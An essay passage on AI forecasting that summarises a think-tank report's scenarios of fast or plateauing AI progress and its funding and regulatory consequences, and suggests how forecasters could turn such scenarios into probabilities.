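The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* takes a broader approach, with five scenarios that have two endings each. They differ in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and in whether one organisation dominates or many compete. The Centre wants policymakers to test their plans against all of them. The report's overview attaches no probabilities, and forecasters can't derive them by counting endings, because the ten endings are not equally likely.

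The Centre's "Plateau" scenario is the most useful for thinking about money. Companies run out of good training data, their agents remain unreliable, a trade war makes data centres more expensive, and investors lose interest. These problems reinforce one another, much as disappointing progress makes a funding shock more likely in the two-world example. In one ending, a last huge training run disappoints and AI shares collapse. In the other, the run succeeds, but criminals later misuse a model that anyone can download, and governments respond by hurriedly banning the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The ban doesn't stop companies from training larger models.

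In this scenario, investment dries up by late 2026. In reality, Anthropic raised a record sum that November. A forecaster could still use the scenario by moving the funding shock to 2028 or later and assigning a probability.

After the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause on leading AI development, Metaculus brought professional forecasters and outside experts together for two days to evaluate AI policies using both scenarios and forecasts. Forecasters in a similar exercise now could estimate the chance of each rule separately under fast and slow progress. None of the public questions on American rules separates the two cases.
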